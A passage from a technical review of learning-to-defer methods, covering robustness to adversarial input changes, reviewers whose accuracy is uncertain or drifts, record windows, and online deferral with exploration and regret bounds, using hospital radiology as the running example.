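When attackers make untargeted changes to a random share of the inputs, the standard rule is most accurate if that share is below about 15%. SARD is best between 15% and 35%, and the model alone is best above that. Using the model alone would be less attractive if attackers could also change its answers.

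The second test involves predicting house prices in California. Each of the three reviewers is a network trained on one part of the state. Without an attack, both methods had a root mean square error (a measure of the typical error) of 0.17. The standard rule's error rose to 0.29 under the untargeted attack and to 0.41 under the worst targeted one, while SARD's never exceeded 0.18. Here SARD also beat the model alone, which had an error of 0.27. The best reviewer depends largely on a home's latitude, so homes with nearly identical inputs may seldom need different reviewers.

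The third test uses Pascal VOC, where the task is to find and label objects in photographs. The two reviewers are networks, one trained on pictures of animals and the other on pictures of vehicles. The score is mean average precision, on which 100 is perfect. The untargeted attack lowered the standard rule's score from 44.4 to 9.7 and SARD's from 43.9 to 39.0. The model alone scored 39.5, and SARD scored between 39.0 and 39.7 under every attack, so SARD preserved the model's performance but almost none of what the reviewers had added.

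### Results when the model and rejector learn together

Montreuil and colleagues tested joint training on CIFAR-10 and on DermaMNIST, which contains images of seven kinds of skin lesion. The targeted attacks were meant to produce a randomly chosen action, which could be predicting any label or deferring to any reviewer.

| Test and method | No attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 82.7% | 27.5% | 19.8% |
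| CIFAR-10, robust | 75.6% | 52.0% | 68.7% |
| DermaMNIST, standard | 83.4% | 30.8% | 27.1% |
| DermaMNIST, robust | 81.8% | 71.1% | 80.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the robust method loses 7.1 points of accuracy on unaltered inputs and gains 24.5 under the untargeted attack, so its overall accuracy is higher if attackers alter more than about 22% of the inputs. On DermaMNIST, this threshold is only 4%, because the robust method loses just 1.6 points on unaltered inputs.

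The DermaMNIST result is less impressive than it looks. About two thirds of the images in HAM10000, the source of DermaMNIST, show ordinary moles, so a system that always answered "mole" would score about 67% under any attack. The robust method scored only about 4 points higher than this under the untargeted attack. A hospital would also need to know how many of the method's correct answers under attack were for images of melanomas.

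The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the deferral loss, because Montreuil and colleagues compare their method only with standard deferral training, which has no defence against attacks. Adapting existing adversarial training for classifiers to deferral, which they leave to future work, might achieve much of the same gain.

The experiments also covered numerical predictions, for which the loss includes the model's largest error over the permitted changes to the input. On Communities and Crime, a socio-economic dataset, robust training raised the root mean square error on unaltered inputs from 9.96 to 12.09. It lowered the error from 18.08 to 12.13 under the untargeted attack and from 56.74 to 19.67 under the targeted one. On insurance records, it raised the error on unaltered inputs from 7.02 to 7.39 and lowered the error under the untargeted attack from 11.61 to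 7.41.

Robust training requires much more computation. For every training example and every possible action, the algorithm searches for the input that changes the scores most. If each search takes $T$ steps, one pass through $n$ examples costs

$$n\,(1+A\,T)\,(C_{\text{forward}}+C_{\text{backward}}),$$

where the two $C$ terms are the costs of running the network once and of computing its gradient once. Ordinary training has the same formula without the $A\,T$. The CIFAR-10 system has ten labels and three reviewers, so with 40 search steps a pass would cost 521 times as much as usual. With 100 labels and three reviewers, it would cost 4,121 times as much. The memory needed barely grows.

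Training only the rejector takes less computation because the labels don't count as separate actions. With one model and three reviewers, the factor is 161. SARD also trained for 1,500 passes on CIFAR-100, three times as many as the standard rule.

### How far the tests apply to human reviewers

The reviewers in all of these experiments were other networks or simulations with fixed error rates, not people. Such experiments can show whether an attacker can redirect cases, because redirection depends on the rejector, but not how accurate people would be on the redirected cases. They also can't show whether a person who suddenly received many unfamiliar films would slow down or notice that something was wrong.

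The assumption that reviewers' answers stay the same is reasonable for people who can't see the alteration. It is less plausible when the reviewers are networks, since the same change might mislead them too. It also fails for alterations that people can see. For example, someone may rewrite an abusive post to get it past a moderator, which can mislead both the software and the moderator.

Each test measured the size of a change in only one way and used one general method to search for harmful changes, which didn't always find the worst one. On CIFAR-100, the standard rule's accuracy was 17.2% under the untargeted attack but 13.4% under the attack towards the weakest reviewer. Both attacks could make the same changes, so the true worst-case accuracy was at most 13.4%. The standard rules on CIFAR-10 and DermaMNIST show the same pattern. The robust rules' true worst-case accuracy may also be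 lower than reported, and these tests can't show by how much.

A stronger test would prove that no permitted change can reverse a decision. *Randomized smoothing* can provide such proofs, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that it works with any classifier. A smoothed rejector would add random noise to many copies of an input and take the most common decision. If a rejector that chooses between one model and one reviewer would defer 90% of the noisy copies, no change with a Euclidean size below 1.28 times the noise's standard deviation can reverse the decision.

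No published study appears to have tried smoothing with deferral, and it would be hard for smoothing to protect against the changes used in the CIFAR tests. Small changes to all 3,072 pixel values can add up to a total size of about 1.7, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. If 90% of the noisy copies of an image led to the same decision, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.4 to cover changes of that size, which would obscure the image. Smoothing is more realistic against smaller changes.

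Even a proof of robustness would cover only the kind of input change it assumes. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) reports stable performance across several datasets and types of image corruption. But it studies deferral between pairs of models, not to human reviewers, and the corruptions aren't designed to fool a particular rejector.

### An uncertain reviewer and an altered input together

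A hospital may have both a new radiologist whose accuracy is uncertain and someone who alters films. The loss that Montreuil and colleagues use can cover both problems if the designer puts pessimistic reviewer accuracies into it. Their paper doesn't state this, but the derivation takes only a few lines.

Let $c_j(x;h)$ be party $j$'s expected loss when the reviewers have error profile $h$. Suppose the uncertainty set is a box, and let $\ell$ be the profile with every accuracy at the bottom of its interval. For every $h$ in the box, the expected loss under attack satisfies

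$$\text{loss under attack}\;\le\;\sum_{j\in R(x)}c_j(x;h)\;\le\;\sum_{j\in R(x)}c_j(x;\ell).$$

The first inequality holds even if the attacker knows which answers will be wrong, because the loss can't exceed the total loss of all the parties within reach. The second holds because lowering a reviewer's accuracy can only raise that reviewer's expected loss. $R(x)$ depends on the rejector, not the reviewer, so a less accurate reviewer doesn't give the attacker any new options. The last sum therefore bounds the loss for any plausible reviewer combined with any permitted change to the input.

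In training, the designer would replace each record of whether a reviewer was wrong with $1-\ell$, using the value of $\ell$ for that type of case. The consistency proof uses only the average loss of each action for a given input, so it still applies, with the same limitations. If alterations might also mislead the reviewer, $\ell$ has to be a lower bound on her accuracy on altered films.

The example with three equally common case types and 10-point intervals shows how the two worst cases combine. Suppose an attacker can switch cases between the model and the reviewer but can't change their answers.

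| Case type | Choice of the worst-case rule | Highest error if the choice is stable | Bound if the attacker can switch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Model | 5% | 25% |
| Type 2 | Model | 20% | 42% |
| Type 3 | Reviewer | 35% | 75% |
| All cases | | 20.0% | 47.3% |

The team is still guaranteed 80.0% accuracy if every choice is stable, but only 52.7% if the attacker can switch every case. The reviewer's low accuracy on type 1 cases didn't matter before because the rule never deferred them, but now an attacker might send them to her.

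This weakens the case for selective deferral. Letting the model decide every case guarantees 78.3%, as long as attackers can't change its answers. The selective rule has a better guarantee only if attackers can switch fewer than about 6% of cases, assuming they switch the same share of each type. If they can also change the model's answers, the model-only guarantee fails too. Deferring every case would still guarantee 74.3%, because attackers would have no software decision to influence, but few hospitals have the staff for that.

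The bound is looser when the uncertainty set excludes a reviewer who is weak on every type at once. The designer could instead find the profile in the set that maximizes the first sum. For a fixed rejector, this is a linear program if linear constraints define the set.

No published experiment appears to have tested worst-case input alterations and worst-case reviewer accuracy together. Mou and colleagues test deferral with reviewers whose accuracy shifts irregularly over time, while in the adversarial experiments, the reviewers' accuracy stays fixed. A first joint test could use CIFAR10H, a collection of people's labels for CIFAR-10 images. Mozannar and Sontag based some of their reviewers on this collection. Those people saw unaltered images, however, so the experimenters would have to collect new labels to find out whether the alterations affect human accuracy.

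## Narrowing the set as reviewers change

A hospital can narrow the uncertainty set as it learns how accurate a newly hired radiologist is. Before she starts, the set has to contain the accuracy profile of every plausible applicant. Each film she reads that has a trustworthy diagnosis to compare with hers makes some of those profiles implausible, and the hospital can recompute the worst-case rule for the ones that remain.

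In the three-type example, the model is right on 80% of type 2 cases. Suppose that applicants are either weak readers, who are right on 78% of these cases, or strong readers, who are right on 98%. The hospital gives the new radiologist 17 old type 2 films and defers type 2 cases to her if she gets at least 16 right. A weak reader passes this test 8.5% of the time and a strong one 95.5% of the time.

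| Rule for type 2 | Accuracy with a weak reader | Accuracy with a strong reader |
|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Always defer | 78.0% | 98.0% |
| Defer if she passes the test | 79.8% | 97.2% |

The test lowers the score by 0.2 points in the worst case and achieves nearly all of the possible gain. Without a test, a rule with the same worst-case loss could defer only 8.5% of type 2 cases and would score 81.5% with the strong reader.

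Seventeen films are enough only because the hospital knows there are two kinds of applicant, whose accuracy differs by 20 points. If it knew nothing about the applicants, 16 right answers out of 17 would give an exact 95% lower bound of 75% on accuracy, and the worst-case rule would still assign type 2 to the model.

### What a rule loses by not adapting

*Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships* (Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2019) proves a stronger result for an AI that works with a user over a series of steps. The user's type determines how they behave and what they want. A fixed policy chooses each action from the current situation alone, ignoring what the user's earlier actions have revealed. In some problems, even the fixed policy with the smallest worst-case regret does arbitrarily worse than a policy chosen with knowledge of the type.

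In deferral, a single case can lose at most one right answer, but the total loss has no limit. With the strong reader, a rule that never defers type 2 cases loses 18 right answers per hundred of them for as long as she stays.

Ghosh and colleagues also limit the loss of a policy that adapts. Their system computes the best policy for each of a list of user types, infers the current user's type from the user's actions, and applies the policy for the nearest type on the list. Its loss is at most

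$$\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{I\sqrt{2\beta\epsilon}\;r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest possible distance between the user's true type and the type whose policy is in use. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly the rewards and the user's behaviour change with the type, and $I$ measures how much the user's actions affect what happens next. The largest possible reward is $r_{\max}$, and $\gamma$ is the weight on later rewards.

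Deferral is simpler when one case doesn't affect the next. A rule that uses an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy sends a type of case to the wrong party only if the estimate's error is at least as large as the accuracy gap between the two parties, and the mistake lowers accuracy on that type by only that gap. An estimate within 3 points of the truth therefore lowers accuracy by at most 3 points on that type. Like the bound above, this is a worst-case guarantee that depends on the estimate being accurate. Accurate estimates are harder to get in deferral, though, because the AI in Ghosh and colleagues' model observes everything the user does, whereas a deferral system observes the reviewer only on certain cases and needs the true label to check whether she was right.

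### Learning from a short test

Tailor and colleagues' system learns from many reviewers how to interpret a short test of a new one. They describe two ways to build it. The designer can train a network for the average reviewer and then adjust its weights with a few training steps on the new reviewer's test answers. Alternatively, a second network can summarize those answers for the rejector, using attention to give more weight to answers on inputs similar to the current one. For a picture of a car, the reviewer's answers on cars count most. They also tried simulating the adjustment while training the first version, to prepare it for new reviewers, but found it hard to balance the performance of the classifier and the rejector.

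They prove that their training loss is consistent, so with enough data the system learns the best rule for each reviewer. But the loss averages over the population of reviewers, so minimizing it improves average accuracy without guaranteeing anything for the weakest reviewer. Misjudging one unusual reviewer has little effect on the average.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* avoids retraining, because the designer can add a reviewer with only a record of that person's past answers and the correct labels. When the conformal set contains several labels, the case goes to the reviewer who has been most accurate on past cases where both the reviewer's answer and the correct label were in that set.

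This method reached 99.57% accuracy with human answers to small photographs and 99.40% on a harder set of noisy images. On the small photographs, it needed up to 11 times fewer readings per consulted person than always asking the most accurate one. These figures are favourable because they use the conformal error level that gave the highest accuracy, and records of all of each person's answers except the one for the case in question. The conformal guarantee applies to the model's set of labels, so neither the reviewer's answer nor the team's accuracy has a worst-case guarantee.

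Both methods rely on a record of the reviewer's current performance. Tailor and colleagues recommend using recently collected test answers, and one of their reasons for adapting is that a radiologist's abilities may decline.

### How far back to look

If a reviewer's accuracy can change, a longer record isn't always better. Suppose it may fall by at most $v$ per case. The records in a window of the last $n$ cases are on average about $n/2$ cases old, so her measured accuracy may be too high by $vn/2$. It also has a sampling error of $s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the normal quantile times the standard deviation of a single answer, $\sqrt{h(1-h)}$. The total margin is about

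$$\frac{vn}{2}+\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window and the smallest margin:

$$n=\Big(\frac sv\Big)^{2/3},\qquad \text{margin}=1.5\,(v s^2)^{1/3}.$$

At the best window, drift accounts for a third of the margin and sampling error for the rest. For a reviewer with a measured accuracy of 88% and a one-sided 95% bound, $s$ is $1.645\times0.325$, or about 0.53.

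| Largest fall per 100 cases | Best window | Margin | Lower bound on current accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1,419 cases | 2.1 points | 85.9% |
| 1 point | 306 cases | 4.6 points | 83.4% |
| 5 points | 105 cases | 7.8 points | 80.2% |
| 10 points | 66 cases | 9.9 points | 78.1% |

The model is right on 80% of type 2 cases, so deferring them is no longer justified when $v$ exceeds about 0.0005, or 5 points per 100 cases. Beyond that rate, no window gives a lower bound above 80%, however long the hospital's archive is. If the bounds for all three types have to hold together, the limit falls to about 3 points per 100 cases. For type 3, where the reviewer leads by 15 points, the limit is about 20 points per 100 cases if only that type's bound has to hold.

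Including older cases can weaken the lower bound on a reviewer's accuracy. If accuracy may fall by 1 point per 100 cases, the bound is 83.4% using the last 306 cases but only 76.8% using a record of 2,000. Giving recent cases more weight helps little, since weights that fall linearly to zero only reduce the 1.5 in the formula to 1.44.

The formulas count only type 2 cases with confirmed answers, but reviewers change with time, as they tire over hours and lose skills over months. If a reviewer's accuracy may fall by 1 point a week, the hospital needs at least 19 confirmed type 2 answers a week to justify deferral. If it confirms only one answer in ten, the reviewer has to read about 190 type 2 cases a week.

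The choice of $v$ is a judgment about the future, but halving $v$ reduces the margin by only about a fifth. A sudden change breaks the assumption behind the formula. If the hospital uses the 306-case window and her accuracy drops overnight from 88% to 73%, the lower bound would take about 70 cases to fall below 80%. The team would make about five extra errors in that time.

Mou and colleagues' study of 2,571 online workers, who each labelled 200 small photographs in one session, gives some idea of how fast people drift. Eighteen workers, fewer than 1%, were more than 10 points less accurate in the second hundred than in the first, nine of whom had passed the dataset's attention checks. A steady fall of that size would be at least 10 points per 100 cases, twice the limit for type 2. But the falls weren't all steady. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated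 sharply, while another dropped to about 15% accuracy for some 20 photographs and recovered.

### Predicting the drift

Some drift follows a schedule. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents, whose drafts agreed less with the final reports as the day went on, apart from a partial recovery around midday. A hospital that knows this can treat morning and afternoon films as separate case types instead of allowing for a large $v$ all day.

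Mou and colleagues build this idea into the rejector in two ways. The simpler version has a separate deferral score for each position in the session, so the rule for the 10th image can differ from the rule for the 40th. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier cases. At each step, the network receives the new image and whether the reviewer's last observed answer was right. If the system hasn't deferred recently, the network keeps receiving that same result.

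The main test used simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed the curves of three of the online workers, compressed into sessions of 50 images. The standard rule in the table was learned from the same data without information about the order.

| Team accuracy | Worker 454 | Worker 1004 | Worker 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate score for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
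| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network, no feedback on the reviewer | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Almost all the gain comes from knowing the position in the session. Feedback on the reviewer's answers adds 0.36 points for worker 454, with a standard error of 0.21, and less than 0.05 for the others. This is a result of the design, because each simulated reviewer got worse at the same point in every session. The experiment is therefore a good test of learning a fixed schedule of changes, but a weak test of noticing an unexpected one.

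Mou and colleagues also replayed the three workers' real answers. The recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the standard rule, although the last gain could be due to chance. The training curves came from these same answers, so the replay can't show how well the system would predict a worker's next session.

In further tests, the reviewer changed after training. When accuracy fell by an extra 15 points for five steps, the recurrent network's advantage during those steps shrank from 3.3 to 2.4 points for worker 454, from 2.2 to 0.7 for worker 1004 and from 0.9 to 0.2 for worker 54. Feedback helped more here, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Five answers are too few to detect a 15-point fall reliably, so feedback could hardly have helped much more.

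In another test, sessions ran ten steps longer than in training and the reviewer's accuracy shifted. The recurrent network did worse than the standard rule in some conditions, by up to 1.6 points when worker 54's accuracy was 10 points lower. The version with separate scores reused its last score and stayed ahead in every condition. A designer concerned with the worst case therefore has a reason to prefer this simpler version.

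In the medical test, which used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist, the recurrent network raised the average AUC from 0.792 to 0.836, but the simulation exaggerated the drift in the radiologist's accuracy. Mou and colleagues took the timing of the drift from the study of residents' reports and first scaled the accuracy to that of real radiologists. At that scale, the drift was too small to change the deferral decision over the week, so they amplified it until accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. They describe the result as a stress test, and it does not show whether adapting to ordinary fatigue would improve a radiology service.

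Their training loss is also consistent, but this result covers only training histories, in which the network receives the reviewer's result at every step. A deployed system's histories have more gaps. The result also concerns average accuracy and gives no lower limit on accuracy when a reviewer drifts in a new way.

### Records that come only from deferred cases

A deferral system normally learns about a reviewer only from the cases it sends her, so a pessimistic rule can keep it from finding out that she is better than assumed. If the interval for her accuracy on type 2 cases starts at 78% to 98%, the worst-case rule never defers those cases and collects no answers on them, so the interval doesn't change even if she would get 98% of them right. An overly favourable estimate tends to correct itself, because the system defers cases to her and records her errors.

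Drift makes this worse because once the rule stops deferring cases of a type, the records for that type age and the lower bound keeps falling by $v$ with every case. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system that rarely defers can't detect when the reviewer recovers. They suggest deferring occasionally to gather feedback, but don't test this.

One remedy is to audit the reviewer by having her also read a random sample of the cases the model decides, without her answers affecting the outcomes. Old films with known diagnoses also work and need no new labels. An audit takes some of her time but doesn't weaken the team's guarantee. It works best if the test films are mixed into her normal worklist, since she may read more carefully when she knows she is being tested.

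The other remedy is randomized deferral, where the system sends her a random share of the cases in a type that the worst-case rule would not defer, and uses her answers as the final decisions. If she might be right on only 78% of type 2 cases, deferring a tenth of them lowers the team's guaranteed accuracy from 80.0% to 79.93%. After about 1,460 type 2 cases, the hospital would have the 146 records it needs for a good chance of justifying full deferral. For most organizations this seems better than an audit, because her time also goes towards real decisions, and if she is right on 88% of type 2 cases, even the trial deferrals improve accuracy.

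If the reviewer's accuracy can drift, the trial share can't be too small. When the system defers one case in ten, her accuracy can fall ten times as far between records as when it defers every case. The trial can eventually justify deferring type 2 only if the share is at least $v/0.0005$, which is about a fifth of the cases if her accuracy may fall by 1 point per 100 cases. At that share, the trial lowers the guarantee by about 0.13 points.

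A hospital could also start optimistically and defer to the reviewer until the evidence shows that she is worse than the model. If she is right on 78% of type 2 cases, the upper 95% bound on her accuracy would take about 1,160 cases to fall below the model's 80%, and deferring to her on those cases would cause about 23 extra errors in total. If she is right on 88% and the hospital never defers to her, it makes 80 extra errors per thousand cases for as long as it keeps relying on the model. Starting optimistically is a poor choice if the hospital has promised never to fall below 80%, but otherwise it limits the extra errors from misjudging the reviewer, which never deferring does not.

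Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, use optimism for experts whose answers need correction. Their example is a weather model that follows daily temperature changes well but always forecasts too high. The system has to learn the correction, and its early attempts make a useful expert look bad. If it then stops asking that expert, it can't get the answers it needs to improve the correction. Their method therefore adds a bonus that favours experts whose corrected error might still turn out to be low.

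They prove that, with high probability, the total expected loss over $T$ cases, relative to the best available choices, grows no faster than $\sqrt T\log T$. The proof assumes that fixed linear models describe both the expected errors and the best corrections, so it doesn't cover an expert who drifts in a way those models don't capture. The system also learns the true outcome of every case, even when it consults nobody, which is realistic for forecasting tomorrow's temperature but not for most diagnoses.

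### Online deferral with a changing pool

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* addresses the two difficulties together. The available reviewers change from case to case, and the system either labels each case itself or defers to one of them. It then learns whether that choice was right, but not what any other reviewer would have said.

To keep learning, the system takes a random action with probability $\gamma_t=\min(1/2,\,t^{-1/3})$ on case $t$, and otherwise takes the action with the highest score. To update the scores, it divides each observed result by the probability of the action that produced it, so that rare actions count as much on average as they would with full information. About 15% of the first thousand decisions are random, and about 1.5% of the first million.

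The random action can be any label or any available reviewer. With two possible diagnoses and one radiologist on duty, two thirds of these trial decisions would be a diagnosis picked at random, which no hospital could accept. If the hospital learns the true diagnosis whichever action it takes, it can tell whether each diagnosis would have been correct without trying it, so it can limit the random trials to deferrals.

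The regret here is the total loss compared with the best single rule chosen in hindsight from a class of linear rules. Its expected value grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$:

$$\mathbb E[\text{regret}]=O\big((BN^{3/2}\rho+1)\,T^{2/3}\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of labels plus reviewers, $B$ limits the size of the rule's weights and $\rho$ limits the size of the inputs. The regret per case shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

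This guarantee is worst-case in one respect, because the order of the cases, the rota and the reviewers' accuracy can follow any pattern, including one that an opponent planned in advance. But the guarantee compares the system with a single linear rule for the whole period, and that rule can respond to drift only through its inputs, such as the time of day. If the reviewers change in ways that the inputs don't capture, even the best single rule may be poor. The proof also assumes that some rule in the class does as well, on the training loss, as the best choice on every individual case.

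The bound is also too loose to be useful at the start. With four labels and three reviewers, and with $B\rho$ and the hidden constant both set to 1, it falls below one error per case only after about 7,400 cases. A new radiologist might take months to read that many, and until then the hospital would need a worst-case rule or a short test to protect its patients.

The paper proves a faster rate, $\sqrt T$, under a condition that hardly ever applies when deferral is useful. Each label's score is its probability, and each reviewer's score is 1 minus the expected cost of asking them. The condition requires one action to have at least $1-1/\sqrt T$ of the total score. The labels' scores add up to 1, so a reviewer can never have more than half of the total. The condition therefore holds only if one label is almost certain and every available reviewer is almost always wrong or too expensive to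 ask.

The main experiment used 100,000 news articles in four categories and three simulated reviewers, each of whom knew two categories and guessed on the others. Their specialities and availability changed during the run. The system mostly consulted reviewers on articles they could classify, and its accuracy rose while the specialities were changing. The system's update method and exploration rate differed from those in the proof, so the regret bound doesn't cover this run. In a smaller test with human labels for photographs, the learned policy was more accurate than a rule based on confidence.
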